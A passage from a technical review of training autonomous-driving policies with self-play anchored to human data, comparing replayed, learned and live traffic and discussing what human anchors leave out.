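Customs that don't appear on a map are harder to learn. If drivers in the new city let one waiting car in at a time, nothing in self-play particularly encourages the policy to learn this, and the penalty pulls it towards Boston's habits instead. The researchers acknowledge that maps don't capture differences in driving culture and social conventions.

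### Replayed, learned and live drivers

Replayed traffic consists of real human movements, including habits no designer thought of. A low at-fault collision rate in this traffic shows that the ego can fit in around what people actually did. But the recorded drivers can't respond to the ego by braking, waving it through or hurrying to close a gap, so the test can't show how a negotiation between them would end.

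A policy can also learn to exploit the fact that replayed cars never react. Policies that the spiced self-play team trained directly among replayed cars had the lowest at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic, at 0.2 to 0.3%, but their rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2% among copies of themselves, which do react. Policies anchored to at least 30 minutes of human driving had a collision rate of 0.2% or less among copies of themselves.

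Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) write in *ARGUS* that "self-play traffic is not human traffic", but the replayed traffic they use to fix this also differs from human traffic, because replayed cars can't respond to the ego vehicle. Their self-play policy scored 61.1 on a benchmark with replayed cars. Further training with replayed traffic in three quarters of the simulated worlds raised that score to 89.3 but lowered the policy's score on another benchmark by 4.5 points. They attribute the low initial score partly to unfamiliar highway speeds and partly to replayed cars running into a cautious ego vehicle from behind. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning not to brake in front of replayed cars, a habit that would be of little use on a road.

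Learned traffic does react, so it can test whether the ego gets through when another driver hesitates or makes room. The result depends on whether people would react the same way. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, warn that cloned drivers cope badly with near-collisions and very aggressive merges, which are rare in recordings. They train simulated drivers by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward based on a second network's estimate $D$ of the probability that an action came from a real driver:

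$$r = \ln D - \ln(1 - D)$$

When $D$ is 0.1, each step lowers the driver's total reward by 2.2. The second network usually recognises simulated actions, so a driver could lose less reward by crashing early, which ends the episode. Konstantinidis and colleagues add an adjustable bonus that keeps the average reward at a chosen level. This encourages drivers to stay on the road, while the second network still guides them towards human-like actions.

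Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in traffic controlled by SPACeR. The planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores in CAT-K traffic did, so the choice of traffic affects the results. Chang and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more realistically, but unrealistic traffic could also lower it. To find out which traffic is better, they would need to know how the planners perform among human drivers.

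None of the three anchored self-play projects tested its policies with live drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say that compatibility with people can only be truly assessed through real-world driving, and suggest virtual reality as an intermediate step. The spiced self-play team describes transfer to the road as an open question. The Tartu team judges its collision rates too high for real traffic. A live test would show how people respond to the ego's behaviour, including whether they take advantage of a car that always yields. But success with a few volunteers or on a few roads would be weak evidence of how a policy handles rare encounters.

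### What an anchor can leave out

The human data may lack the drivers an ego most needs to practise with. Something that happens once in ten hours of driving has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a 30-minute sample. HR-PPO and spiced self-play also clone only the drivers of Waymo's recording vehicles, who were experts. Their driving is a sensible model for the ego but a poor one for distracted or hostile social vehicles. Arief and colleagues estimated β from ordinary traffic at a junction, which is a better source for modelling such vehicles.

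Self-play without an anchor covers situations that careful people rarely get into. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two planners that start close to the edge of the road. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained on human recordings drifts off the road. Human recordings contain few such recoveries because good drivers seldom need them, whereas a self-play policy constantly gets into trouble while learning.

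Training on a wider range of situations helps only if they resemble ones the ego vehicle will meet. The free policy in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* learned among fast drivers who drive through narrow gaps, and practice with them doesn't teach an ego vehicle to deal with a slow driver looking for an address.

Training traffic could mix drivers anchored to human behaviour with drivers that are not. The spiced self-play network already takes λ and its reward weights as inputs, although these were held constant in the published experiments. Varying λ during training could produce drivers ranging from human-like to unconstrained, much as varying β produces drivers ranging from obstructive to cooperative. A designer could then use the human-like drivers for most encounters and some of the others for situations missing from the recordings.
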